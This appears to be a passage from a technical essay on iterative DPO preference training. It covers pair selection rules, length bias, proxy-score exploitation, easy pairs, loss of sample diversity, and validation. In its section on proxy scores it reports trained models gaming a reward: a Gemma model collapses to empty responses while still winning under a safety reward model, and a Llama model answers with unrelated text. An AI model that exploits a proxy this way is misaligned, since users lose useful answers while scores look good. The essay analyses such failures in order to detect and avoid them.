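The researchers suggest using the best of all n samples as the preferred response and the worst of five random ones as the rejected response. With this rule, performance kept improving up to 200 samples for three of the four models, and up to 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for 2 SD below the mean, but if scores are normally distributed, it averages only 1.2 SD below. The worst of 8 averages 1.4 SD below, the worst of 16 averages 1.8 and the worst of 60 averages 2.3. The 8 or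 16 samples in Dong and colleagues' pipeline are therefore probably too few to cause the decline, unless the scores have a long lower tail.

They attribute this to the reward gap growing with n until the logistic loss saturates. But the DPO loss contains the policy's log-ratios, not the reward model's scores, so a larger score gap can't saturate it directly. Perhaps the worst of several hundred responses is a failure the policy rarely produces, so learning to avoid it does little to improve ordinary responses.

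Other studies find smaller or different effects. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared rules for selecting pairs in preference training with images, and required the rewards in every pair to differ by at least 5 points. With this minimum in place, the choice of rule made little difference. Choosing the largest gap gave an average score of 61.0, compared with 60.8 for a random gap and 60.0 for the smallest.

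*Random Is Hard to Beat* compared random selection with a rule that first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy (are the most varied), then picks the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implied reward, η log(π/π₀). Both methods got the same number of labels. In the harmlessness tests with Skywork, a strong reward model, as judge, random selection won by 4 points on one model and was within a point of the rule on the other two. With GPT-5-mini as judge, random selection won on all three models, by between 3 and 19 points. The rule also took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random selection.

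Although the paper calls this rule uncertainty-based, its second step selects for a large reward gap. The result therefore isn't evidence against an enhancer that selects for uncertain reward differences.

Melikidze and colleagues estimated the quality gap between responses with an ensemble of reward models, and their quality-gap rule clearly beat random pairs for DPO. The rule needs a judgement on only two responses per prompt, while best-versus-worst selection requires the judge to assess all 30, one from each language model in the pool. They report that their rules matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. Choosing the pair well can help more in such a varied pool than among samples from one policy.

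### Responses grow longer each round

In the hybrid run, the average response length rose from 161 in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third. The final model's responses were only 9% longer on average than those from offline DPO, which averaged 241, so length is unlikely to explain its whole advantage. In the Zephyr run, however, the length-controlled win rate was 6 points below the raw one.

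When responses grow longer during training, the usual cause is a reward model that favours length. Dong and colleagues sampled responses to 2,000 prompts and measured the correlation between score and length for each prompt. The correlation averaged 0.19 for UltraRM and 0.06 for their own reward model. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, responses averaged 745 in length after training with UltraRM and 656 after training with their own reward model.

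Even a small correlation between score and length matters because selecting the best and worst samples magnifies its effect. If scores and lengths are roughly normal, the best of 16 samples is on average longer than the worst by 3.53 times the correlation, in standard deviations of length. For a correlation of 0.19, this is 0.67 SD. When the same model labels a random pair, the preferred response is only 0.21 SD longer. Best-versus-worst sampling therefore roughly triples the length difference that DPO learns from, and the next round samples from a policy that already writes longer responses.

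Dong and colleagues subtracted 0.001 from the reward for every character in a response before ranking the samples. A response 1,000 characters longer than another needs a reward more than 1 higher to rank above it. Average response length fell by 42%, from 656 to 382, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. Performance also improved on some academic benchmarks, although accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 80.7% to 78.8%.

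The Arena-Hard win rate, which has no length control, fell from 29.1% to 22.1%. Dong and colleagues suspect that this benchmark favours wordy responses, but the shorter responses may also have left out useful detail. A developer can start with the length penalty that makes the penalized score uncorrelated with length among responses to the same prompt. This penalty equals the correlation between the original scores and length, times the standard deviation of those scores, divided by the standard deviation of the lengths. The preferred responses in new pairs should then be about as long as the rejected ones. If people complain about missing detail, the penalty is too large.

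### The proxy score rises while ability falls

A shrinking average length can be a worse sign than a growing one. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on harmlessness labels from a safety reward model. Its average response length fell from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and 59 after 200. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the trained policy still beat the starting one more than 70% of the time under the reward model. Xiong and colleagues warned of this failure, writing that a policy maximizing a safety reward would avoid answering.

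The text can also stay fluent but be unrelated to the prompt. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with a small DeBERTa-based reward model replied with a remark about an election. Qwen models trained on random pairs with the same reward model had an average win rate of 98%, but their accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 5 points.

The warning sign is a rising proxy score together with falling scores on tests that the proxy doesn't grade. A developer should run a few such tests during each round and read some responses, because the Gemma model's responses had already halved in length by step 100.

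Better labels have the most direct evidence of any remedy. When Skywork or GPT-5-mini supplied the labels in the same harmlessness tests, average benchmark accuracy changed by −0.8 to +1.2 points for every model and both selection rules. For problems with known answers, the developer can check the answers instead of using a learned proxy. Xiong, Shi and colleagues checked only final answers, and their training improved a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model by 6.4 points on GSM8K, to 83.9%, and by 5.1 points on the harder MATH benchmark, to 51.2%. Those gains are relative to supervised fine-tuning, so they show that checking answers is enough for useful training, but not how it compares with using a proxy on the same problems.

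### New pairs are already too easy

DPO learns little from a pair that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin. Let z be the implied reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The pair's DPO update is proportional to σ(−z), which is 0.5 when z = 0 and 0.047 when z = 3. A developer can average σ(−z) over each round's new pairs before training on them. If the result is close to 0.05, the average pair has about a tenth of the effect it would have had at the start of training, when z = 0.

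A lower training loss does not always mean a better model. *Finding the Sweet Spot* compared six datasets that shared the same preferred response. The best-versus-worst pairs had the lowest loss, but several of the other datasets produced better models. Dong and colleagues saw a lower training loss with UltraRM than with their own reward model, but the resulting model did worse on AlpacaEval.

Selecting response pairs with a wide gap can cause the problem if the developer measures the gap by the policy's implied reward. A wide gap there means the policy already separates the two responses, so there is little left to learn if the judge agrees with the order. This may be why the selection rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* did poorly with a good judge. A wide gap in a separate reward model's scores, by contrast, makes the label more reliable.

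*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) combines the two measurements. Its rule picks the pair with the largest value of

σ(−z) · Δq,

where Δq is the difference in quality according to a separate scoring function. A pair with a quality gap of 4 and z = 3 scores 0.19, while a pair with a gap of 1 and z = 0 scores 0.5, so the rule picks the second. At the very start of training, when the policy equals π₀, every z is zero and the rule is the same as best-versus-worst sampling. The researchers found that choosing the pairs once and then training for several epochs was more stable and worked as well or better.

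*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also uses the implied gap to find difficult pairs. It reports better reward models and DPO policies than selection by margin. Both papers select training pairs from a fixed source, so their results support the remedy but don't test it in an iterative loop. Selecting difficult pairs also risks picking mislabeled ones, which look difficult too. Multiplying by Δq gives some protection if the quality scores are reliable.

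### The samples become alike

The optimal policy is more concentrated than π₀, so some loss of variety is expected. It becomes a problem when the samples no longer differ in the ways the labels are meant to capture. The signs are that a growing share of prompts have identical samples and that the spread of scores within each prompt shrinks.

Entropy is another measure, which *Random Is Hard to Beat* estimates as the average negative log-probability of several sampled responses to a prompt. Each response's log-probability is summed over its tokens, so the estimate increases with length, which can hide a loss of variety. As the average length in the hybrid run grew from 161 to 263, the entropy per token could have fallen by 39% without changing the total. Developers should therefore divide by the number of tokens.

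Keeping the prompts with the highest entropy may help fragile models. In the harmlessness tests with the safety reward model, Gemma models trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy over three runs (standard deviation 15.9), which is about what one collapsed run in three would produce. With the entropy rule, the average change was +0.1 (standard deviation 0.4). However, the rule changed both the prompts and the pairs, so the study doesn't show which change prevented the collapse. The benefit was smaller with stronger models and judges.

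Pairs can also become repetitive when the samples are still varied. In the earlier example with four responses, ranking by estimated reward chose the same two every time, so it never compared responses that differed in candour. One of Melikidze and colleagues' rules, double reversed Thompson sampling, draws two reward functions at random from those that remain plausible, then pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other. If the plausible weights in the example follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ⁻¹, about 2% of the selected pairs would differ in candour, which would provide more than 1,000 such labels over 60,000 comparisons. This rule was one of the two that did best overall in their tests, although they didn't measure its effect on variety over repeated rounds.

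### Choosing the final round

A weak validation set can lead to choosing the wrong round's main agent. If the proxy that supplied the labels is also used for validation, the chosen round will tend to be the one that exploits the proxy most. In the Gemma run that ended in empty responses, selecting the checkpoint by proxy win rate would have yielded a model that no longer answered.

DPO's validation loss is also a poor guide. Xiong and colleagues found that the model with the best UltraRM score could appear after two or three epochs, so they chose the offline baseline by UltraRM scores on validation prompts. That was reasonable in a simulation where UltraRM defined the true reward, but a developer with human users has no model that defines it.

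Benchmark scores can also be misleading. One of Dong and colleagues' models had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 44.84%, far above the 31.3% of the one they released, but its academic results had dropped significantly. They relied on human evaluation of randomly chosen prompts to decide which model to present. A different configuration of the AlpacaEval judge also raised the released model's score from 31.3% to 37.2%. This 5.9-point change is about two-thirds of the gain from iteration, so all rounds need the same judge and settings.

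The validation set must also be large enough. Suppose one round's model is better than another's on 55% of prompts. With 100 prompts and no ties, the worse model will come out ahead about 16% of the time. With 400 prompts, this falls to about 2%. A developer can compare the rounds on several hundred new prompts, using a judge that had no part in the labelling, and rule out any round whose benchmark accuracy has dropped. If two rounds are too close to separate, the earlier one is usually the safer choice, because its model has had less training in which to learn to exploit the proxy.
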